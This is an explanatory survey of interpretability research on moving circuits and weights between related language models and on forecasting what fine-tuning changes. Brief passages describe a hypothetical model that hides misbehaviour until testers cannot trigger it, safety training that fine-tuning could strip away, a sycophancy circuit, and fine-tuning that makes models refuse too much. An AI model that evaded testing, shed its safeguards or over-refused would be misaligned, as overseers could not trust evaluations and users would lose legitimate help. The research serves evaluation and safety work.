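# Transplanting learned mechanisms between language models, and predicting what fine-tuning will change

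## What a mechanism is and what the claim says

A mechanism in a language model is the set of parts that cause a given behaviour, together with the way those parts interact. Mechanisms form during training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output is good. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but they don't design the mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out afterwards what the numbers do, and most of its findings explain one behaviour in one model.

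If researchers know which parts of a model produce a behaviour, they should be able to put those parts into a second model and see the behaviour there. They should also be able to predict what further training will change, because that training acts on the same parts. Experiments can test both expectations, and most such experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. An attention head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a share of its attention, and brings information from the tokens with the largest shares to the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works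 on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are its neurons.

Each component computes an update from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector, so a component F turns x into x + F(x). The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

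The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the components produce while the model processes a text, and they differ from text to text. A researcher can intervene on either, but an edit to the weights is permanent, while an overwritten activation lasts for one run.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The base model is the model before this training, and the fine-tuned model is the result. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains fewer numbers. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns an addition BA, where the inner dimension shared by the matrices B and A, called the rank, is small. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained such additions on 18 language models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which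 has about 1.5 billion weights, a LoRA of rank 8 had 9.2 million trainable numbers.

### Finding the responsible parts

The standard tool for locating a mechanism is activation patching, which replaces one activation during a run with its value from another run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing that MLP's output with the saved one. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the MLP carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter.

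The choice of prompts determines what such a map can show. For example, patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would identify the components that handle the language of the text but miss the ones that look up the city.

In patching, a researcher can paste good activations into a run that goes wrong, to test whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, or paste bad activations into a run that goes right, to test whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Suppose component C fires only if A and B both do. Breaking A alone stops C, but restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still wrong. If C instead fires when either A or B does, restoring A is enough, and breaking A alone has no visible effect. Some real models contain this second arrangement in the form of backup heads, which do little until another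 head fails and then compensate for a large part of the loss (about 70% in one experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite). As a result, breaking an important head can make it look less important than it is.

A set of components found this way, with the connections between them, is called a circuit. Other explanations use a direction, which is a vector in the space of activations that represents a concept or a behaviour. To find a direction v, researchers usually average the activations at some layer over texts that show the behaviour, then subtract the average over texts that don't. Steering means adding a multiple of v to the residual stream in later runs, so that h becomes h + αv. If v is a good direction, the behaviour gets stronger. Researchers can also subtract a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version on the same texts. Gröger and colleagues did this and found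 that LoRA training on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks had shifted the activations for different inputs in nearly the same direction.

### Why weights can move between relatives and not between strangers

Subtracting one model's activations from another's, or copying weights between them, makes sense only if the same position means the same thing in both models. A very small network shows what goes wrong when it doesn't.

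Suppose network P has one input x and two neurons. Neuron 1 outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Neuron 2 outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds these outputs, so it computes the absolute value of x, and both 3 and −3 give 3. Network Q has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so its output matches P's for every input. If we copy neuron 1 from P, with all its weights, into position 1 of Q, it replaces Q's neuron for negative inputs and leaves Q with two copies of the neuron for positive inputs. Although the neuron worked in P and was copied correctly, Q now turns 3 into 6 and −3 into 0.

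The neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes. A network with L hidden layers of n neurons each has (n!)^L possible orderings, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and nothing makes two separate training runs settle on the same one. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes further symmetries in transformers. The heads within a layer can be reordered too. Inside a head, multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix M and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of M leaves every attention score unchanged, though some designs restrict which M will work. The entire residual stream can also be rotated once the normalisation weights have been absorbed into neighbouring weights, which doesn't change the model's output,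 provided that everything that writes to the stream applies the rotation and everything that reads from it undoes it. After a rotation, a direction that represented French in one model is an arbitrary mixture of features in the other.

Li and Shen measured how much this matters by blending the weights of separately trained models with identical architectures. They used the loss barrier, which is the highest loss along the path from one model to the other minus the average loss of the two ends. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For Pythia models with a billion weights, the barrier was 4.60. Rearranging the weights to match as closely as possible did not help (4.75). Using gradient descent to learn rotations and head transformations that made the blends predict well lowered it to 0.23. The same method left a much higher barrier for another model, OLMo-7B. Anything transferred between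 separately trained models therefore needs a learned map first, and that map may not be good.

A base model and its fine-tuned version don't have this problem, because fine-tuning starts from the base model and keeps the arrangement of its neurons. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, layer by layer. Nearly every weight matrix had changed, yet the average cosine similarity (1 for lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) was above 0.99 in every pair. Wang also ran the two-neuron example at full size. Shuffling the 8,960 neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B changed that layer's output only by rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its MLP weights and those of the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. The close match therefore comes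 from the models' shared history, and two models that merely compute similar things would not have it.

This is the condition of shared coordinates. Common ancestry usually secures it, but enough further training can destroy it. The Qwen2.5 models for code and mathematics descend from the general Qwen2.5 base, but Wang found cosines of only 0.53 to 0.75 after their long continued pretraining. Another of Wang's tests is closer to a transplant. It moves a single layer of the descendant step by step to the base model's values, so the descendant ends up with one of its ancestor's layers. In four instruction-tuned models, the loss on ordinary text never rose by more than 0.0062 along the way, whichever layer was moved. In the 1.5-billion-weight code model, it rose by as much as 9.09. Llama-3.2-1B falls in between. Its cosines are 0.99 or better and most of its layers can be moved with little effect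 on the loss, but moving its last layer raises the loss by 2.76, so a high cosine is a good sign but doesn't guarantee that every layer can be moved safely.

### The two halves of the claim

The first half of the claim is that transplants should work. A transplant puts a donor's weights, activations or directions into a recipient without training the recipient on the task. *Beyond Learning* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, which overwrites the recipient's weight matrix with the donor's. It treats two matrices as compatible if they have the same name and shape. Networks P and Q would pass that check, so the method relies on the donor and recipient being related, as they were in the paper's experiments.

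The usual score for a transplant is recovery, the share of the gap between recipient and donor that it closes:

recovery = (recipient after transplant − recipient before) / (donor − recipient before)

In one run by Yoon and colleagues, the recipient, Phi-3.5-mini, solved 16% of a set of mathematics problems, and the donor, its predecessor Phi-3-mini, solved 30%. After they copied 64 weight matrices from the donor, the recipient solved 26%. Recovery is (26 − 16) / (30 − 16) = 10/14, or 71.4%. This figure is imprecise because the test had only 50 problems. The scores correspond to 8, 15 and 13 correct answers, so one more or one fewer correct answer after the copying would have changed recovery by 14 points. Each answer changes recovery by more when the gap between donor and recipient is smaller.

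The second half of the claim is that forecasts of fine-tuning should come true. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations in French. Someone could forecast the change in behaviour, such as how often the model will answer in French; its location, meaning the layers, heads or directions that will carry the new behaviour; or side effects, such as worse arithmetic or a greater readiness to help with harmful requests. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Anyone who glances at the training data can guess that the model will answer in French more often, without knowing anything about the network. Location is hard to guess without looking inside the model, but on its own it interests mainly researchers. A developer would most like to know about side effects, since nobody trains for them and people test only for the ones they have thought of.

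Such forecasts may be possible because several experiments suggest that fine-tuning makes mostly shallow edits to mechanisms the base model already has. If so, a map of those mechanisms should narrow down what the edits can do.

### Where the hope comes from

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the question before the experiments began, asking how far a foundation model and the many models adapted from it share the building blocks of their decisions. Among early results, the one in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) did most to make extensive sharing plausible.

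Merullo and colleagues started from a circuit that other researchers had mapped in the smallest GPT-2 model. The circuit predicts the next word in sentences where Matthew and Robert are together and Robert gives a ring to someone, so the correct word is "Matthew". Some attention heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads pass on a signal about the repeated name, which turns the attention of the mover heads away from it. The mover heads copy whatever they attend to into the prediction, so they copy the remaining name, "Matthew". Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in the larger GPT2-Medium, along with a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

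Merullo and colleagues then tested a different task, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT2-Medium always named one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Patching showed that 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same as in the name task. The notable exceptions were the three inhibition heads, which gave a noisy and useless signal, and the negative mover head, which was nearly idle. Based on the name circuit, the researchers forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

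This is useless as a repair, because one has to know the answer to know which colours are wrong. Part of the gain is also unsurprising. The negative mover head demotes what it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours should help, and intervening on it alone brought accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads (81.5% alone) are better evidence, because they work mainly through other heads. If the name circuit was the right account, the mover heads downstream should now attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right one. Although the intervention did not change the mover heads directly, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average and their contribution roughly tripled.

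This led Merullo and colleagues to hope that researchers could understand models well enough to predict how changes will affect their behaviour on new data, which they call a core promise of interpretability. Their own experiment falls short of that, because it moved nothing between models and involved no fine-tuning. In GPT2-XL, the largest model in the family, the two tasks shared none of their ten most important heads, although several heads still played the same roles in both. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) gives partial support across model sizes. It describes a learned mapping that starts from the importance scores of a small model's components and often recovers a working circuit in a larger one, over two model families and six tasks.

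### Hubinger's objection

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had already raised a doubt about using prediction to measure understanding in a March 2023 post, *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. He wanted developers to show that they understand their models, and considered asking them to predict how a model will generalise. This was attractive because people worry about whether a model will turn on them when it gets the chance, and that depends on how the model generalises.

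Hubinger gives two reasons for doubt. First, it is unclear why skill at predicting generalisations that can be tested should carry over to the ones that matter, which may be impossible to test. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the solution to a problem its testers cannot solve, such as the factors of a very large number, so they could not trigger the misbehaviour. Second, good predictions need not come from understanding, because one could train a similar model and observe what it does.

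Forecasting a model's behaviour precisely enough, over enough kinds of test input, may require some grasp of the circuits involved. But if the model behaves differently after testing, a forecaster who had perfectly learned its behaviour under test would still be wrong about what it does later. GovAI's later *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a more modest use of prediction, in which evaluators forecast the results of a second set of tests from a first set, and their success shows how far to trust the tests. That use seems right, but it doesn't answer Hubinger's first point.

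Hubinger's second point applies especially to fine-tuning, because researchers can already forecast some of its results without understanding how they arise. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions of the dataset and a short trial run to predict how well a model will perform after fine-tuning, without looking for a mechanism. Luo, Long and colleagues tested the method on more than 1,300 runs of one Qwen model.

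### What counts as evidence

Researchers should therefore fix a forecast before training starts. A model has hundreds of attention heads and many possible directions, so it is usually easy to find some that fit the explanation afterward. The forecast should also beat forecasts that ignore the mechanism. Otherwise, the explanation may get credit for results that could have been predicted from the training data or a short trial run.

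A plausible explanation can even make a forecast worse. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports on language models that forecast the loss of training runs. On one group of fine-tuning runs, Claude Opus 5 had a skill score of 0.565 when it saw only the loss curve up to a cutoff. With a full description of the run, including how many times training would pass over the data, the score fell to 0.007. The typical drop in loss it predicted was now 2.7 times the real one, and 43 of its 47 explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting. Both are real phenomena, and the reasoning was sensible enough.

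Chance also affects the result of fine-tuning, so identical set-ups can produce quite different models. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) separates the part of the result determined by the match between data and model from the part added by the randomness of training. A forecast that comes true in a single run may have done so because of that randomness.

In a transplant, the parts singled out by an explanation have to do better than the same number of random parts of equal size. Copying every weight of the donor gives 100% recovery but shows nothing, because the recipient has become the donor. Copying a random half of the weights may also close much of the gap. Merullo and colleagues made a similar comparison in their colour task. When they stopped three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours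 would achieve. When they did the same to three random heads from the same layers, accuracy stayed at 49.9%.

Random controls can also show that a result owes less to training than it seems to. Gröger and colleagues found that a trained LoRA moves each input along a common direction with a cosine of 0.91, but a LoRA filled with random numbers does the same with a cosine of 0.84. The two LoRAs differ in which direction that is. When they separately trained a single constant vector per layer to do the same tasks, its cosine averaged 0.64 with the trained LoRA's direction and 0.06 with the random one's.

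Finally, a part needs testing by removal as well as by installation, because the two tests can give different answers. When Gröger and colleagues tried both on their adapters, either piece alone preserved most of what LoRA had gained on the 17 tasks. Keeping only the constant vector at each weight matrix, and discarding everything that varied with the input, preserved 85% of the gain. Taking the vector out and keeping the rest preserved 61%, and two other ways of taking it out preserved 84% and 75%. The first result was therefore not enough to show that the vector was the mechanism. Where the model had to learn an arbitrary rule, a letter cipher or a lookup table, the adapter did depend on the vector, which alone kept 74% of the gain and whose removal left only 26%.

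## Whether fine-tuning keeps the circuit it starts from

A behaviour may run through different parts of a base model and its fine-tuned version, even though their weights are usually nearly identical. Transplants and forecasts are both easier if the parts are the same, because the base model then has the components that a transplanted part depends on, and a circuit map made before training still applies afterwards. The early studies, published in 2023 and 2024, mostly found that fine-tuning reuses existing circuits. A 2025 study of arithmetic found a good deal of rewiring, and the experiments of 2026 have found both reuse and rewiring.

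### The same heads, working better

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) studies entity tracking, the ability to recall the information a text gives about each thing in it. Each prompt lists seven boxes and the object in each, and the model then completes a sentence about one box. If the apple is in Box F, the model should complete "Box F contains the" with "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be correct 14% of the time, and Llama-7B was correct 66% of the time. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic alone, Goat-7B (with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (without LoRA), reached 82%.

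To find the circuit in Llama-7B, the researchers used path patching, which replaces the signal on one connection between two components and leaves the rest of the run alone. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly, worked backwards to the heads that feed those, and dropped any that contributed less than 1%. This left 72 heads, counting a head again if it works at a second place in the text. They fall into four groups that act in turn:

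- Five structure readers work at the first mention of the box's letter and gather information about that part of the list.
- Twenty position detectors work at the letter in the question and use this information to establish where in the list the object stands.
- Seven position transmitters bring the position to the last token.
- Forty value fetchers use it to attend to the right object and copy its name into the prediction.

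The detectors and transmitters in the middle of this chain carry the answer's position in the list, rather than the object's name or the box's letter. Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching between two prompts with different objects and boxes. The answer was third in the list in one prompt and first in the other. When they copied the outputs of the detectors or transmitters from the former prompt into the latter, the model named the third object in the latter's list, which was the right answer to neither prompt.

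The researchers then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, holding every other attention head at its average output. Faithfulness is the accuracy of the circuit alone divided by the accuracy of the whole model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Llama-7B's 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
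| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0% or 1%. In Goat, the original circuit alone does better than all of Llama-7B, so fine-tuning must have improved those heads or the MLP layers around them, which the researchers left running.

The rest of Goat's accuracy depends on more heads. A new search in Goat found 175, in the same four groups with the same functions. Prakash and colleagues call this set roughly a superset of Llama's circuit, but it includes only 54 of the original 72 heads. Their appendix has better evidence of reuse. When they kept only these 175 heads active in Llama-7B, without changing any weights, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, about two thirds of the gain from arithmetic training. Some of the silenced heads had presumably made the right answer less likely.

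Their last experiment transplanted activations between the models. They ran the same prompt through both and replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama-7B with Goat's. Replacing the value fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to Goat's accuracy, but that output already contains the object's name, so the patch largely supplies the answer. Replacing the transmitters' output is a better test because it holds only a position, which Llama's own value fetchers still had to turn into a name. Accuracy rose substantially there too, so the later part of the base model's circuit could use the fine-tuned model's better signal without modification.

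### A thin layer over an old ability

Nobody knows exactly what Llama-7B had learned before its fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building models with abilities they had chosen. They made some with Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, using a program that counts how often the letter a occurs in a string. They trained other small transformers to count letters in strings produced by a formal grammar, a set of rules for generating sequences. Then they fine-tuned the models to count b instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one.

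Models that had hardly practised counting b took the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an ability that is still there. If that is right, removing the wrapper should bring the old ability back. They searched for the neurons whose deletion would most help the model count a. When the learning rate in fine-tuning was low (a hundredth of the one used in pretraining), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the models able to count a again and worse at counting b.

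They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on the residual stream after each block. The probe could usually recover the number of a's, even though the model no longer gave that number as its answer. This alone would be weak evidence, since a model can hold information it never uses, but the pruning result shows that the rest of the network could still turn the information into an answer. In the compiled models, the old ability was directly visible in the attention heads. Heads trained to help count b kept attending to a, except when the learning rate was high and the shortcut was missing.

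The wrapper account also predicts that a hidden ability should return within few steps of retraining. After training the models to count b for 10,000 steps, the researchers trained them to count a again. Models that had plenty of practice with b in pretraining recovered the old ability in 100 to 1,000 steps. Models for which b had made up only one pretraining example in a thousand took about 3,000. A comparison model that had started out counting b needed 4,500 steps, and learned to count a only at the higher learning rate. The models that had counted a before were therefore faster, as predicted, but their lead over the comparison model was smallest where the signs of a wrapper had been clearest.

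A test on models that write children's stories supports the same conclusion. Jain and colleagues trained these models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. One version wrote twists in 12% of its stories after the fine-tuning and in 56% after 30 steps of retraining. A comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining went from 12% to 31% in the same number of steps. All but one of the percentages in their table are multiples of one sixteenth, so most of them probably rest on about 16 stories, and any single comparison is weak evidence. Still, all six fine-tuned versions wrote twists more often than the comparison model at step 30, although some had never really stopped writing them. Jain and colleagues warn that if safety training is also a wrapper, a developer could remove it by fine-tuning the model on something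 harmless.

Fine-tuning can also leave behind a mechanism that the developer wants to remove. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on data in which 60% of the images contained a tiny box whose position gave away the correct label. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. Afterwards it classified 75.7% of box-free images correctly, which could have hidden from a developer that it still relied on the boxes. When the researchers kept a box and swapped the picture around it, the classifier gave the label that went with the box 83.4% of the time, where chance is 10%. Clean images never activate the part of the classifier that detects boxes, so training on them does little to change that part.

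Lubana and colleagues reduced the figure to 8.75% by pushing the weights away from the original until a loss barrier separated the two models. Ordinary fine-tuning did replace the mechanism when the learning rate was high or when every training image had contained a box. In the second case, the classifier had learned nothing about the pictures themselves, so it had no useful alternative mechanism.

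### Arithmetic the base model gets wrong

People more often fine-tune a model because it does a task badly. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies had picked tasks the base model could already do, or had fine-tuned on general data. They chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that Pythia-1.4B does badly. LoRA fine-tuning at rank 32 raised its accuracy from 18.3% to 80.5% on additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 92.7% on continuing number sequences.

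For their circuits they needed a score for every edge, an edge being a connection that carries one component's output to another. The method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, uses gradients to estimate how much the result would change if the signal on that edge came from a corrupted prompt, for example one with a minus sign in place of a plus. They kept the top 5% of edges, repeated this at successive checkpoints during training, and calculated a change rate:

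change rate = average over all steps from one checkpoint to the next of (number of parts that changed / number of parts in the initial circuit)

A circuit consists of nodes, which are components of the model, and the edges that connect them. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes during fine-tuning. They also changed more than nodes in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and under full fine-tuning. Most of the edges added or removed were in the middle layers, the new nodes were mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a new circuit largely by reconnecting components that were already in the old one.

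The measure itself produces some of this contrast. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges is selected, so nodes necessarily look more stable than edges. An edge can also drop out just because other edges now rank above it, and if it returns at the next checkpoint, that counts as two changes.

Their practical test is more convincing. They gave a larger LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and the model reached 82.7% on the addition and subtraction problems and 92.2% on the sequences. When they gave the larger rank to five random layers instead, with the same number of trainable weights, it reached 77.5% and 81.7%. The changed edges do seem to show which layers benefit more from extra trainable weights. But the method can't yet predict what fine-tuning will change, because the model has to be fine-tuned once to find out which edges change.

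### Why the results seem to conflict

What each base model could do before fine-tuning may explain why these studies differ. Llama-7B could already track boxes far better than chance, and arithmetic training made its existing circuit work better. Pythia got most of its problems wrong and had no circuit worth strengthening. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps from their starting values, so one would expect it to use a working mechanism if the model has one and build one otherwise.

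The studies also used different measures and different training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to this. Prakash and colleagues measured how well the old circuit performs in the new model, while Wang and colleagues counted the parts that had changed. Goat's circuit also changed a great deal by a count of parts, since 121 of its 175 heads were not in Llama's. Goat was never trained on the box task, whereas Pythia was trained on the same kind of problem it was tested on.

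Even so, the division leads to different forecasts for a new fine-tune. Suppose a company trains a model on customer-service conversations in French. If the model already writes good French, the heads and directions that handle French before training should still handle it afterwards, only more strongly. Any unwanted behavior that the conversations don't trigger should survive, and a little training in English should bring back English answers. If the conversations also teach a complicated refund rule that the model has never seen, a map of the base model should be a fair guide to which components will be involved but a poor guide to how they will connect. Most of the change should come in the middle and later layers.

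### Tests from 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, come closest to testing the division directly. They followed circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through ten passes over the fine-tuning data. Their measure, circuit distance, takes the effect of each edge on the output before and after training and adds up the absolute differences:

circuit distance = Σ |effect after − effect before|, over all edges

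Circuit distance was smaller for tasks the model had already mastered than for tasks it had not, as the division predicts. Attention components changed much more than MLPs. But circuits for mastered tasks also changed. On a task about gender, where the model started above 85% accuracy, fine-tuning replaced many of the critical components, and circuits changed even when initial accuracy was 100%. Strengthening an unchanged circuit would also increase circuit distance, but it can't explain the replaced components. The division is therefore a matter of degree, and high accuracy before training doesn't guarantee that the circuit will stay the same. For this reason, *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to predict the later circuit instead of relying on the present one.

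In other experiments, fine-tuning changed the circuit much less. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied prompts that contradict what a model remembers, so that it can answer from either the prompt or its memory. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and, in most of the resulting models, disabled each of the 336 attention heads in turn. Seven or eight of the eight most important heads were the same as before training. None of these heads were among the top eight for recalling facts from memory, so they are not simply important for every task.

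Before any of this training, Gupta and Gupta had also computed a direction that separates cases where the model follows the prompt from cases where it follows its memory. One of the nine methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. With the direction subtracted, the DPO model followed the prompt 42.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of equal size. Adding the direction to the starting model produced 35% of DPO's gain without failing their checks for side effects. The subtraction probably removed more than the gain, since the starting model scored 46% with a random direction added. But a direction that is fixed before training and still controls the behaviour afterwards is close to what researchers need to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. The starting model had already been through instruction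 tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction dates from pretraining.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, did go back to pretrained models to study how a model abandons a correct answer when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B". Most of the base models did this in plain text but seldom in chat format, mainly because in that format they seldom got the answer right to begin with. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained such a remark. In chat format, it then abandoned correct answers at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the remark reversed 54% to 73% of these changes of answer, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%.

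Reading the 200 examples would not reveal this side effect, but knowing about the heads in the base model would have given someone a reason to test for it. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, strengthened the effect, increasing the influence of users' remarks and similar cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two model families, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions before and after this stage, which moved the influence of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. One family failed the first control because swapping some random sets of layers worked as well. Those sets had included a layer with an important head from the circuit, and new random sets without that layer moved the influence by less than 30%.

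By contrast, in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a Llama model with about a billion weights learned new facts through continued pretraining, and the overlap with its original circuit for factual knowledge dropped sharply in the first pass over the data and kept falling. How much of the circuit remains also depends on the training method, so a forecast has to consider more than whether the task is new. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit than models trained on example answers, with each method at its best score on the new task.

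How much of a circuit survives also depends on whether one compares neurons or larger components. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the 200 most important neurons in base and instruction-tuned models for three tasks, including naming capitals and subject-verb agreement. Base models can surely do these two tasks, yet only 24 to 58 of the 200 neurons for each were the same after tuning. The neurons were concentrated in the same layers in both versions. A circuit can thus stay in the same layers, and perhaps the same heads, while most of its top neurons change.

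Lists of top edges can be even more erratic. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) studies bias in favour of one's own group and against outsiders. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare preserved 92% of the top 300 edges for own-group bias in GPT-2 Small but only 2% in Llama-2. After fine-tuning on a different dataset, Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for own-group bias but 84% of those for the two kinds of bias combined. It seems unlikely that one mechanism vanished while the combination hardly changed, so some of the swing probably comes from how the method ranks edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In one task, removing the top 10% of components, ranked by the attribution method that Wang and colleagues used, did no more damage than removing random components of the same capacity.

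The most useful thing for a developer to know about a base model's circuit may be which other behaviors depend on it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes small transformers that had learned two copying tasks. Depending on the mix of pretraining data, a model either handled both tasks mainly through the same part of one attention layer, or relied on attention for one and an MLP for the other. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to refuse one task, those with shared circuitry were more likely to refuse the other as well. Both kinds of model could have had the same refusal training, so a forecaster could not have predicted from the fine-tuning examples alone which would refuse too much.

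## Copying weights between models

If fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's existing components, a weight matrix from one version of a model should still work in another. Researchers can test this with the most literal kind of transplant, overwriting some of the recipient's matrices with the donor's.

### Overwriting whole matrices

Yoon and colleagues copied weights between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. Every weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer was a candidate for copying if its name and shape matched in both models. They left the embeddings, normalisation layers and output layer unchanged.

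To choose among the candidates, the researchers ran both models on the same problems and compared the size of each matrix's output. If h(t) is the output for the newest token at step t, and it has d entries, then

a(t) = (|h₁(t)| + … + |h_d(t)|) / d

score = average over problems and steps of |a(t) in the donor − a(t) in the recipient|

They then copied the K highest-scoring matrices, trying K = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The score measures only the change in the average size of a matrix's output, so a matrix whose output has changed direction completely but kept its size scores zero. An unchanged matrix can also score highly if an earlier layer now sends it a different input.

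The researchers tested both models on 50 problems from a mathematics benchmark, with different limits on answer length. At each limit, they copied weights from the model that scored higher to the other. The table gives their best result for each limit, converted from percentages to correct answers out of 50.

| Donor → recipient | Token limit | K | Donor | Recipient before | Recipient after | Recovery |
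|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 → Phi-3 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 300% |
| Phi-3 → Phi-3.5 | 64 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 100% |
| Phi-3 → Phi-3.5 | 128 | 64 | 15 | 8 | 13 | 71% |
| Phi-3 → Phi-3.5 | 256 | 8 | 17 | 17 | 18 | undefined |
| Phi-3.5 → Phi-3 | 512 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 100% |
| Gemma base → tuned | 32 | 128 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 100% |
| Gemma tuned → base | 64 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 4 | undefined |
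| Gemma tuned → base | 128 | 64 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 25% |
| Gemma tuned → base | 256 | 64 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 20% |
| Gemma tuned → base | 512 | 64 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 33% |

In the first row, the headline result, accuracy doubles from 6% to 12% although the donor reaches only 8%, so recovery is (12 − 6) / (8 − 6) = 300%. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to synergy between the copied matrices and the rest of the recipient. But the recipient went from three correct answers to six, and the donor had only one more correct answer than the original recipient. If copying had added one correct answer instead of three, recovery would have been 100%.

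The researchers also chose the best of five values of K on the same 50 questions they used to report the result, without confirming it on a separate set. Choosing the highest of five noisy scores tends to overstate the gain. Even if copying only changed which borderline problems came out right, the best of five attempts would often beat the original score by one or two questions, and six of the ten gains in the table are no larger than that.

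They didn't test randomly chosen matrices either, and that control matters here. Phi-3-mini has 32 layers with four attention and MLP matrices each, so K = 64 replaces half of them and K = 128 replaces them all. In Gemma-2-2B, 64 matrices are about a third of the total. The largest gain, from 8 correct answers to 13, therefore came from copying half of the donor's matrices, and a random half might have done as well. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the skill is located in a few modules.

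The copied skill may not be mathematical. Phi-3 is far ahead of Phi-3.5 with a limit of 128 tokens, but they tie at 256, and Phi-3.5 is ahead at 512. Phi-3.5 probably writes longer solutions and gets cut off, so the copied matrices may have shortened its solutions without making it any better at solving problems.

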